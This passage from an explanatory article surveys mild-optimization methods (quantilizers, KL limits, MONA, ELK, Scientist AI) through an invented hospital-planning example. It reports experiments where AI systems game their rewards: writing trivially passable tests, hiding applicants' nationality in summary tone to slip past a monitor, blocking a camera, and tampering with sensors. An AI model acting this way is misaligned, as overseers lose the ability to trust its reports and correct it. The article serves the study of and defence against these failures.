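0.3 × ln(0.3/0.000001) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.999999) ≈ 3.78 − 0.25 = 3.53.

Best-of-100 can make a disaster at most 100 times as likely, which raises the risk from one in a million to one in 10,000. A limit of 3.6 nats allows the same average change, but under it a disaster can become 300,000 times as likely, a risk of about 30%, because a large change to one rare event can count for no more than small changes to many common ones.

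Whether a model uses its limit this way depends on the score. If training subtracts *λ* times the divergence from the average score, the ideal result multiplies each plan's probability by *e* to the power *S*/*λ*, where *S* is the plan's score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Combining the penalty with a cap on scores therefore limits how much more likely any plan can become. With scores between 0 and 10 and *λ* = 2, no plan can become more than about 148 times as likely. But if an error gives one disastrous plan a score of 100, its multiplier is *e*⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, and the model will write that plan almost every time.

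A bonus for plans that people are likely to write can fail even more simply. If the generator adds the bonus to each plan's score and picks the highest total, it always picks the same plan. If a person were equally likely to write any of ten billion plans, the generator would make that one ten billion times as likely. According to *When to use quantilization*, many ways of mixing imitation with optimization have this flaw, and their possible losses have no limit.

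### When the base distribution isn't safe enough

All these bounds multiply the rate of harm in the base distribution, so they help only if that harm is rare. In the invented hospital figures, competent human planners caused serious harm 0.5 percent of the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could raise this to 50 percent. Choosing among five samples could raise it to 2.5 percent, which would fail the test of being no more dangerous than a human plan, although the officer's choices might cause harm much less often than that.

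The base distribution usually comes from a model's predictions of what people would write. If people would write a certain disastrous plan once in a million times but the model writes it once in a thousand, the bound on its probability at *q* = 0.01 is 10 percent instead of one in 10,000. An ordinary user might never notice the difference, since even the model's rate is low. Michael Cohen and colleagues have found that imitators can predict human behavior unreliably in unfamiliar situations, where such errors would matter most.

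People's plans also change. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid handing its task to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution, as it was for most human plans in 2015. A hospital manager today might easily write "have an AI system optimize the appointment schedule", and a quantilizer based on managers' plans could make this step much more common. The bound applies to this step as it does to any other, and the harm the bound allows depends on what the new system would do.

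Repeated use adds to the risk even when each plan is within its limit. If a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 produces 1,000 plans, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 percent. For 1,000 plans from the base distribution, it would be 0.1 percent.

Expected harm can rise more when it comes from a combination of choices. Suppose the generator picks a staffing plan and a booking plan separately, each from the best tenth. In the base distribution, only one pair in a hundred has both parts in the best tenth, but now every pair does. If only those pairs are harmful, because they take both nurses and appointments away from follow-up patients, expected harm rises a hundredfold. Picking the two plans together, from the best tenth of all pairs, would limit the rise to tenfold.

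Limits on an AI's individual decisions provide almost no protection if it makes enough decisions. In one thought experiment, an AI buys or sells a single share every minute, and its base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, then runs the record as a program after a million trades. The AI's trades might spell out the code of a dangerous AI, even though no single trade was more than twice as likely as under the coin toss.

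*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* handles sequences of decisions by assuming that harm comes as a separate penalty at each step. This assumption makes it efficient to calculate a policy, and it suits a hospital where each lost appointment does its own damage. It doesn't account for the danger in the trading example, where no trade is harmful by itself. Choosing the whole sequence at once avoids the assumption, but the number of possible sequences grows so fast that finding the best hundredth may be impractical.

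Harm that is tolerable from one person may also be intolerable when many copies of a generator cause it at once. Suppose one manager in a thousand would fill vacancies by offering double pay to nurses at neighboring hospitals. If a single hospital does this, its neighbors can cope. If a thousand hospitals use the same quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, up to about 100 of them may do it in the same month, and small hospitals could lose the staff they need to stay open. The base distribution records how often people write a plan and how much harm it did when few others did the same. The proof still holds if *c* measures each plan's harm when many copies act at once, but nobody has observed that situation.

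The bound limits success as well as harm. If people would write a working plan once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 finds one at most once in ten million. Arbital makes the related point that a quantilizer may fall short of good long-term outcomes if they are very unlikely to begin with.

### Agents that aim for a range

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has worked on agents that don't maximize a score. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, describes an agent whose user specifies acceptable ranges for several measures at once. In one example, the agent is asked to buy ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, for at most one euro each. The hospital might ask for a median wait of 30 to 40 days and between 95 and 105 percent of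 last year's follow-up visits.

Before each step, the agent works out which average results are still possible. It then chooses an action, possibly at random, and sets a new target for each possible outcome so that the overall average stays within the range. If the agent's model of the world is accurate and the range is achievable, the method is guaranteed to succeed. There are usually many ways to succeed, so the agent can favor cautious actions.

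The approach differs most from a quantilizer in how it avoids dangerous plans. A quantilizer relies on dangerous plans being rare in the base distribution, while Dima and colleagues can add explicit safety criteria to steer the agent away from them. In an online discussion, a member of the project argued that random choice isn't enough because unsafe ways of reaching a goal may be too common. But the agent is only as safe as its criteria, because no ratio bound limits the harms they miss.

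The guarantee also applies to the average result. A plan with an even chance of a 10-day or 60-day wait averages 35 days, which is within the hospital's range, but both possible waits are outside it. A criterion that penalizes unpredictable results could exclude this plan. A limited target can still conflict with what people want. One critic pointed out that an AI asked for only a few trillion paperclips might still fight anyone who tried to shut it down before it had made them.

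Heitzig's later work moves back toward maximizing, but with a different objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes that an AI should favor actions that leave people able to achieve many possible goals, without guessing which goals they actually have. A person who can be sure of reaching any one of eight goals has a power of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Goals that the person can't reach reliably count for less. With the paper's recommended setting and no delay, four goals that can each be reached half the time give 0 bits, while two certain ones give 1 bit.

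The measure also gives more weight to people who have little power, so taking over the region's booking systems would tend to score badly if it left the smaller clinics' patients with nowhere to get care. The AI maximizes only "softly", choosing better actions more often without always choosing the best. Unlike a quantilizer, it has no base distribution of human plans to stay close to. Its safety depends on whether the measure captures the kinds of power that matter to people and whether the AI correctly predicts how its actions will affect them.

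## What experiments show about mild and strong optimization

The bounds on quantilizers and repeated sampling limit how much harm a search can add, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how much harm to expect. Since 2022, researchers have measured what happens as they optimize a language model's output more and more strongly for a score. Typically, optimizing for an imperfect score improves the output at first and later makes it worse. Most of these experiments test short answers, not plans.

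### A learned score and a gold score

Measuring this with people would be expensive, because they would have to judge a huge number of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large model in place of people. It gave every answer a "gold" score, which the researchers treated as the answer's true value. They used the gold scores to mark which of two answers was better, and trained smaller models on these comparisons. The search then used the smaller models' learned, imperfect scores.

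The researchers searched by taking the best of *n* answers (best-of-*n*) and by reinforcement learning. With each method, the learned score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

Simple formulas fit the curves. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score is

*d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*, and *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

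Here *α* measures how much the search helps at first, and *β* measures how quickly errors reduce that gain. For best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*, going from the peak back to zero takes an enormous number of samples.

| Answers compared | Gain in true value, as a share of the peak |
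|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 91% |
| 50 billion | 0% |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and tested it at 60,000, so the last row is far beyond anything they tested. Even so, the decline is much gentler than in the invented hospital with ten units of staff time, where comparing 100 plans destroyed about three quarters of the true value. The hospital's score ignored care completely, whereas a score learned from comparisons at least roughly reflects much of what the gold model rewards.

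The gold score falls because the learned score stops tracking quality among extreme answers. For example, a scorer might learn that longer answers are better, which is true up to a point, but the search keeps favoring longer answers past that point. Random errors alone wouldn't make the gold score fall. If they followed a bell curve and were independent of quality, a stronger search would waste some effort on answers that scored well by chance, but it would still improve the result.

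Larger scorers and more training data both helped, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the model that wrote the answers five times larger hardly changed where the gold score peaked. This is mildly reassuring, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. They also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can manipulate the scorer, which their models could not do.

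A KL penalty stopped reinforcement learning earlier but didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, although this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also diverged far more than best-of-*n* for a similar improvement, so a limit of, for example, 6 nats can be too strict for reinforcement learning and too loose for best-of-*n*.

Some newer methods train the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate scorer, and they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

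### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that with *M* comparisons, the largest achievable gain grows like √(ln *M*) and the best amount of divergence to allow grows like ln *M*.

Suppose people have compared 500 pairs of hospital plans. Those pairs can include at most 1,000 different plans. If people compare every plan with every other, 500 comparisons are enough to rank only 32. If the comparisons give no information about other plans, a generator that searches a million plans can do no better than choose the best of the plans people have compared. When the values of plans follow a bell curve, the best of *m* plans is about √(2 ln *m*) standard deviations above average, so going from a thousand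 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent.

That assumption is extreme, since a real scorer also learns about plans that resemble the ones it has seen. Yet the rule fit well when Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-score experiment with a much larger gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per question. It explained about 99 percent of the variation in the peak for their smallest scorer. Growth in proportion to ln *M* fit that scorer almost as well, so it is more certain that the peak grows slowly than that the formula is exactly right. A hospital network would struggle to collect a million judgments about plans, and even more to collect a million results, so its data would support only a modest search.

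### Scores with rare, enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a limit on KL divergence can fail completely. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

In one analysis, the score is the true value plus an error. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, a model can stay within any KL limit, however small, and reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no gain in true value.

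Suppose that before training, the chance that a plan scores above *t* is 1/*t*³. Training raises this chance to 10/*t* and otherwise changes the model as little as possible.

| *t* | Chance of a score above *t* after training | Rise in average score | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

In the last row, the model's behavior is unchanged 99.999 percent of the time. A few extremely high scores raise the average by 15, and if those scores are errors, the hospital doesn't benefit from them. The same method doesn't work when the tail is light. If the chance of a score above *t* were *e*⁻ᵗ, the same change would raise the average by 10 and take about 10 nats in every row.

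"Catastrophic" is slightly misleading here, because the theorem implies only that the search is wasted. The search would be harmful if the plans with huge errors were also dangerous.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two real scorers, using tens of thousands of random strings and chatbot outputs. One test on random strings was ambiguous, but the results generally pointed to light tails. They also used an attack program to search for strings with extreme scores. A chatbot that produced the best of these strings 1 percent of the time would diverge from its original behavior by about 13 nats, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

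Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a scorer's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, relaxing the KL penalty can raise true value without limit, so light tails alone don't explain the decline either. They suspect that the errors are related to true value, so that the answers a scorer overrates most are also worse.

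A hospital can rule out this failure by choosing a score with an upper limit, such as the reduction in waiting time. If patients now wait 60 days, no plan can cut the wait by more than 60 days. A score based on profit has no such limit, and adding one can cause other problems. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to limit the size of its biggest losses.

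### Staying close to an imitator

A KL limit is also only as good as its reference model, which is usually trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to such a model can be a much weaker constraint than staying close to the people themselves.

Suppose hospital managers would never write a certain harmful plan, but the imitator writes it with probability 1 in 1,000. The imitator is still excellent, because the managers diverge from it by only 0.001 nats. After training, a model could write the harmful plan half the time and still be within 2.8 nats of the imitator. Its divergence from the managers would be infinite, because it does something they never do.

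More data can solve this in familiar situations by teaching the imitator that managers never write such plans. But in a new situation, the imitator has no record of what people do, so a careful predictor has to allow for many possibilities.

Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer could run and gives shorter ones more weight. One such hypothesis is that managers will behave as usual until something unprecedented happens, such as the first week in which software makes every booking in the region, and will then do whatever maximizes the score. Nothing in the data contradicts it. If the extra clause takes 20 bits to describe, this hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. A model that waits for the event and then follows the clause incurs a one-time penalty of about 14 nats, however long it goes on maximizing afterward.

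More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the penalty extremely slowly.

The researchers also ran an experiment, because no real model is an ideal imitator. An AI teacher talked with an AI student and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Both started as Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. They gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

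With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to leave its turns empty. The student then left its turns empty too, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The teacher also changed its line spacing to fit in more empty turns. With 10 nats, it behaved similarly but less reliably. GPT-3.5 preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat version in 89 percent of comparisons and to the 10-nat version in 85 percent.

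A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. The trained teacher's behavior was therefore probably further from people's than from Mixtral's. This supports the part of the argument about imitators but doesn't confirm the theorem, in which the simple behavior is to maximize the score itself.

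They propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it. If three hypotheses give a plan chances of 1 percent, 0.1 percent and zero, the imitator gives it zero. With high probability, a model within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the people. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

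### Softer choices and more cautious scores

Other methods already work on current models. One of them, *soft best-of-n*, resembles a quantilizer because it chooses at random among good options. It draws *n* answers and picks one with probability proportional to *e* to the power *λr*, where *r* is the answer's score. When *λ* is 0, every answer is equally likely, and as *λ* grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-*n*.

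Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tested soft best-of-*n* on 60,000 answers to one request. They set the score equal to the true value except among the top 5 percent of answers, where a higher score meant a lower true value. From about 50 samples onward, soft best-of-*n* with the best *λ* achieved a true value about 10 percent higher than ordinary best-of-*n*. With ordinary trained scorers, it also avoided the decline in true value. However, their method for finding the best *λ* needs the true values of a sample of answers.

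Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that is too general. According to it, the curve for best-of-*n* has at most one turning point for any bounded true value, so a developer who had found a peak could stop looking. As a counterexample, suppose a plan is good only if its score is between the 50th and 70th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.99th. Best-of-2 finds a good plan 26 percent of the time, best-of-10 only 12 percent, best-of-1,000 about 90 percent, and best-of-100,000 almost never. Real scores may seldom behave like this, but a hospital shouldn't assume that the first peak it finds is the only one.

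Another approach is to lower the scores of unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the scorer's internal activity on typical answers to school mathematics problems. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so they subtracted its error from the score. They tested this on the same kind of problem and on two harder sets. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers at the best sample size, followed by the percentage with 512 samples.

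| Problems | Score alone | Score and caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| Varied hard reasoning | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

Caution prevented most of the decline on school mathematics. On the harder problems, the scorer was so unreliable that the best method picked the most typical answer without using the score. This is encouraging for methods that stay close to familiar output, but a typical plan isn't necessarily safe. For example, a plan that moves follow-up slots to new patients could look ordinary.

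### From short answers to plans

The experiment that comes closest to testing plans uses simulated robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose up to 75 short sequences of movements for a robot arm. A simulator predicted where each sequence would lead and scored it on progress and safety. The arm carried out the first five steps of the highest-scoring sequence, and then the process repeated. The researchers deliberately added errors to the predictions, for instance by misplacing objects by around ten centimeters.

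Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 still helped on average. The share of attempts that finished safely rose from 43.8 to 47.0 percent, and the share that broke a safety rule fell from 10.3 to 9.1 percent. With accurate predictions, the share that broke a rule fell to 4.5 percent, so prediction errors eliminated about four fifths of the reduction in rule-breaking that the search could have achieved.

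On some tasks, more candidates led to more rule-breaking. When the arm had to put down a banana, going from 5 candidates to 50 raised the rate of rule-breaking from 40 to 80 percent. However, the researchers picked out this task because the effect was large, and they made only ten attempts at each setting.

They also tried discarding every sequence that the simulator predicted would be unsafe. In one set of recorded decisions, this filter still let through 95 unsafe choices when there were 5 candidates and 161 when there were 75. The chief operating officer who rejects every plan with a serious harm on its list of side effects uses the same kind of filter.

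Soft selection also helped here. With one type of error, it raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 percent and cut rule-breaking from 7.8 to 5.2 percent. The improvement was much smaller with misplaced objects. No single setting was best in every case.

A hospital would find it harder than these researchers did to tell when to stop. The researchers could look up the true value of an answer or a movement immediately, but a hospital plan's true value may take a year to appear, and the hospital can carry out only one or two plans. It therefore can't draw the curve for its own plans and would have to guess where the peak is from experiments on quite different tasks.

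Average quality can also hide rare disasters. Suppose a search improves 99 percent of answers by an average of one standard deviation, but the other 1 percent are now the worst possible, three standard deviations below the original average. The overall average still rises by 0.96 standard deviations. That may well be a success for short answers, but a hospital wouldn't accept a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in exchange for somewhat shorter waits.

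Longer outputs can also drift further in total, because developers often apply a KL penalty to each piece of text. A limit of 0.01 nats per word allows 1 nat in a 100-word answer and 20 nats in a 2,000-word plan. Twenty nats was enough for the AI teacher to fall silent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence, which for a plan means the divergence across the whole document.

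## Ways of combining machine search with human choice

A hospital network that wants an AI system's help with its waiting times can have a person choose at any of several points in the process. Five questions help compare these designs: what the score is, how many candidates the generator compares, whether human approval counts toward the score, whether the output can do anything before a person acts on it, and what the design guarantees, if anything.

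Unlike most other designs, quantilizers and choice among *k* samples put a known limit on the factor by which expected harm can rise.

### The best five out of ten thousand

In the arrangement most people probably picture, the generator compares 10,000 plans, ranks them by the predicted cut in the median wait, and shows the chief operating officer the top five with a summary of each. The officer picks one or none. The score doesn't include the officer's approval, and a written plan has no effect unless someone carries it out.

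The design works well when the score covers nearly everything that matters, or when laws and contracts rule out the worst plans. The machine then handles tasks that people do badly, such as comparing thousands of staff rotas, and the officer adds local knowledge, such as a landlord who won't allow evening opening. A list can also reveal a trade-off that a single plan would hide, for example that the second plan costs half as much and is only a day slower.

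But the top five plans in one ranking are often five versions of one idea. If giving away follow-up slots cuts the wait most, all five plans will do it, and the officer will be choosing only between details such as clinic opening hours. A better list would contain the best plan of each of several kinds, such as the best that leaves follow-up visits alone and the best that installs no new software. The officer would then also see the slightly less certain plan that keeps the safety committee, though this approach helps only with harms that someone has already thought to name.

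A developer may also be tempted to train the generator on the officer's past choices, which would easily spoil the design because plans would then be scored partly on how likely the officer is to approve them.

### Armstrong's 25 decisions

People can also write the options before any search begins, as in Armstrong's proposal to consider only the futures that follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions. The decisions might determine which of 25 very different AIs to switch on together, or which charities to support. A machine predicts all 33,554,432 (2²⁵) futures, and people choose the one they like best.

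This set of futures is too small to be likely to include a siren world, and it should be much better than a random sample of the same size. People chose the decisions for their importance, so Armstrong thought the set very likely to include an acceptable future. He called it "absolutely crucial" that none of the 25 AIs itself be searching for futures that pass inspection, because switching on such an AI would bring back the unlimited search. Unlike an evening clinic, an AI on the list can also act by itself once someone approves it.

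A fixed list gives much the same bound as *k* samples, with the number of plans on the list in place of *k*. With five decisions there are 32 plans. The officer can read them all, and even the worst choice is at most 32 times as harmful as the average plan.

With 25 decisions, the factor is 33 million. Reading the plans at one a minute would take 64 years without a break, so a machine has to rank them. The list covers only a small fraction of all possible futures, but if one combination in a million is disastrous, perhaps because it closes the hospital's telephone line in the same month that it moves all bookings online, the list contains about 34 disasters. A machine using a score that happens to favor them will find one.

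The example also shows how a harmful combination of options could go unnoticed, since the officer might approve every option separately without considering any two of them together. A patient team could check all 300 pairs of the twenty-five decisions, but it probably wouldn't check all 2,300 groups of three. The design is also limited to plans made from options that someone put on the list.

### Rating the outcome instead of the plan

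Someone who can't follow a plan may still be able to judge where it leads. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies a design that relies on this. Its example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond.

A predictor takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show after those actions. People rate samples of the predicted footage, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted footage would earn a high rating, and carries it out. In a hospital, the predictor might forecast next year's dashboard of waiting times, and the officer would rate dashboards instead of reading plans.

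This would let people use plans far too complicated for them to follow, which they can't safely do if they judge plans by reading them. But the score now depends on whether people approve of a picture, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a photograph in front of the camera, gets the same rating as one that stops the thief. The hospital's equivalent would be a plan that removes old referrals from the database. According to a commenter on *ARC's first technical report*, the online announcement of the work, we should expect such plans because it is often easier to control what people observe than to control everything else.

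More sensors help up to a point. Suppose the best honest plan has a 60 percent chance of success, and the search has found a trick that fools any one sensor 90 percent of the time. With three sensors that must each be fooled separately, tampering succeeds 73 percent of the time, so the search picks tampering. With five, tampering succeeds only 59 percent of the time, so the search picks the honest plan. If a stronger search then finds a trick that works 99 percent of the time, the vault needs 51 sensors before the search picks the honest plan again. Christiano and colleagues favor having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, partly because they would rather not have powerful systems searching for ways to fool people.

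They would prefer to question the predictor. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense have computed that the camera would be covered. Developers could train an extra part of the model, a *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", using simple cases where people know the answer.

Two very different reporters would score perfectly. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms, while the *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, which is when the answer matters. Mistakes in the training answers would favor the simulator, since it would reproduce them.

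The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for solutions. One group of entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a direct translator gives different answers about a real diamond and a fake that look identical on camera. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter earns this reward by varying its answers at random.

Without an honest reporter, this design does not guarantee a safe plan. In one way it is worse than having a person choose from a list of five plans, because the search looks from the start for plans that people will judge to be good, and the SmartVault acts without showing anyone the plan. A hospital could have someone read the plan before it is carried out, but the search would already have selected that plan for how good it makes the dashboard look.

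### Separate systems propose, criticize and forecast

In all these designs, one system finds the plans and also supplies most of what people know about them. In 2023 Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed the *open agency model*, which divides up the work the way organizations do in large projects. When a city builds a bridge, rival firms submit designs, outside engineers look for weaknesses, officials choose, and contractors do jobs with limited scope and budgets. Drexler would give AI systems many of these roles and leave the important decisions to people.

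For the hospital, several generators might each propose a plan. Critics would earn reward for each flaw that a diabetes nurse confirms, and forecasters would earn it for predicting waits and follow-up visits accurately. The officer would read each proposal alongside its criticisms and forecasts. After approval, staff or software would carry out one stage at a time, with a budget for that stage only.

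Each role has its own score, and the officer's approval doesn't count toward the scores of the critics or forecasters. This removes one reason for critics and forecasters to slant the report, since they gain nothing if the officer approves.

Extra critics, like extra human reviewers, help most if their mistakes are independent. But many AI systems learn from similar data, and a hospital might well use three copies of one model. If 10 percent of harmful plans contain a harm that this model can't recognize, a hundred copies will still miss at least 10 percent.

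The division can break down in other ways. Sending each proposal back until the critics stop objecting has the same drawback here as with the diabetes nurse. Forecasts are hard to score, because a hospital that carries out one plan in five never learns what the other four would have done. Systems in different roles might also cooperate against the people they work for. Drexler thinks this becomes harder as the systems become more numerous and varied, which is plausible but not quantified.

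### Approval before the results are in

When a plan takes a year, a generator can use early proposals to make its later ones score well. For example, it might propose a new definition of "waiting" in March, then a schedule in September that does very well under that definition. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the March proposal for the September result, even if nobody understood the connection.

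Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a way to train a system without that reward. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the work comes from Google DeepMind. At step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action that maximizes

*r*ᵢ + *γr*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …,

the present reward plus all later ones, with *γ* setting how much later rewards count. MONA drops everything after the first term and adds an overseer's approval, *A*ᵢ, so the action has to maximize only

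*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ.

The overseer's approval of a step is an estimate, made in advance, of how much the step will help later. The system can still learn to take steps that help only months later, but only if the overseer could see at the time why they would help.

Suppose an honest definition of waiting earns a reward of 0.8 in March and leads to 0.5 in September, while a rigged one earns 0.7 and leads to 1.0. If later rewards count in full, ordinary training favors the rigged definition, because its rewards total 1.7 and the honest one's total 1.3. MONA uses only the March reward, so it favors the honest definition. The overseer doesn't have to notice the rigging, as long as the rigged definition doesn't look better than the honest one.

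The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three small settings. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. An automated judge rewarded tests for being correct but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass, so it scored high but wrote bad programs. With MONA and the same rewards, the model scored lower but wrote better programs. The setting was rather artificial, since the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

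In another setting, the model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality matched the correct decision every time, while cash flow matched it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with suspicion, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality rarely flagged the summaries. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions, which were about as accurate as possible without using nationality.

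This shows that hidden messages can arise in ordinary training, but not that the monitor caused them. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it.

The last setting was a grid on which an agent had to push a box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes for double the reward. The MONA agent didn't, but the approval it received came from a policy that already behaved well. With less accurate approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all.

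Overseers have to approve a plan based on what they expect it to do, before seeing its results. When the researchers instead gave each loan summary to a frozen copy of the model and approved the summary if the copy made the right decision, the hidden messages returned, because the copy also responded to the tone. Trials at the hospital carry a similar risk. A trial at one site can help the officer decide whether to continue, but if developers reward the generator for the trial's results, they restore its incentive to make results look good.

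Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes an AI's incentive to control later states and rewards. The AI still has an incentive to win approval for its current step, even by misleading the overseer. This is a serious limit for a generator that writes a whole plan at once, because the plan is then a single step, and MONA doesn't discourage the generator from burying the loss of follow-up visits on page 12. The hospital would have to ask for one decision at a time, each small enough to judge.

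MONA would also lose good ideas that nobody can appreciate in advance. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, it played a move that leading Go players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have discouraged it. Partly because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose tricks people could still mostly detect and correct. That advice may already be out of date for agents that work unsupervised for a day or more.

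### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, wants people to rely on a system that has no aims, which he, Cohen and colleagues call a *Scientist AI* in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Developers would train it to explain data and estimate probabilities, never to please people or achieve particular outcomes. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop it, describes a generator "held accountable by a neutral estimator". This resembles Drexler's division of work, with an especially trustworthy forecaster in one of the roles.

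The training data would separate facts from claims. If a hospital announces that it has halved its waiting times, the data would record only that the hospital said so, and the system would have to estimate whether the claim is true. This is meant to keep the system from just imitating what people write, including their boasts and lies.

To check another AI's plan, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the plan would break a safety rule, such as "don't harm patients", under at least one plausible meaning of the rule. If the estimate is above a threshold that people have set, the plan is rejected before the officer sees it.

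*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) explains how to make such estimates cautious. Suppose three theories fit the data and give the chance of serious harm as 1, 2 and 15 percent. If plans are allowed only when the risk is below 10 percent, the average estimate of 6 percent would allow the plan, but the highest estimate would stop it. If one of the three theories is true, the highest estimate can't be lower than the real risk. However, one theory that overestimates the risk can block many good plans, and the guarantee fails if all the theories are wrong.

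*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea mathematically. Its system, the Predictor, must also estimate the effects of its own answers. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would. It then estimates a 30 percent chance that telling the user would cause a harm its designers have listed, so the user gets no prediction.

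Training might still produce a Predictor that quietly underestimates harm. The main theorem limits the chance of this:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If all the Predictors that training could start from are grouped by how well they fit the data, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The quantilizer's bound is also a base rate times a limit on how much that rate can grow.

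Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. They expect *R* to be small because a major harm would take many errors that fit together. They imagine a chatbot that drives 100 healthy users into severe mental illness, with the Predictor wrongly approving 100 dangerous messages to each. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and it is so small almost entirely because it assumes independence. One false belief about what distressed people can cope with could produce all 10,000 errors.

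Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* for a real system, as noted in the paper. Tests could show that *R* is too large, but they can't by themselves show that it is small enough.

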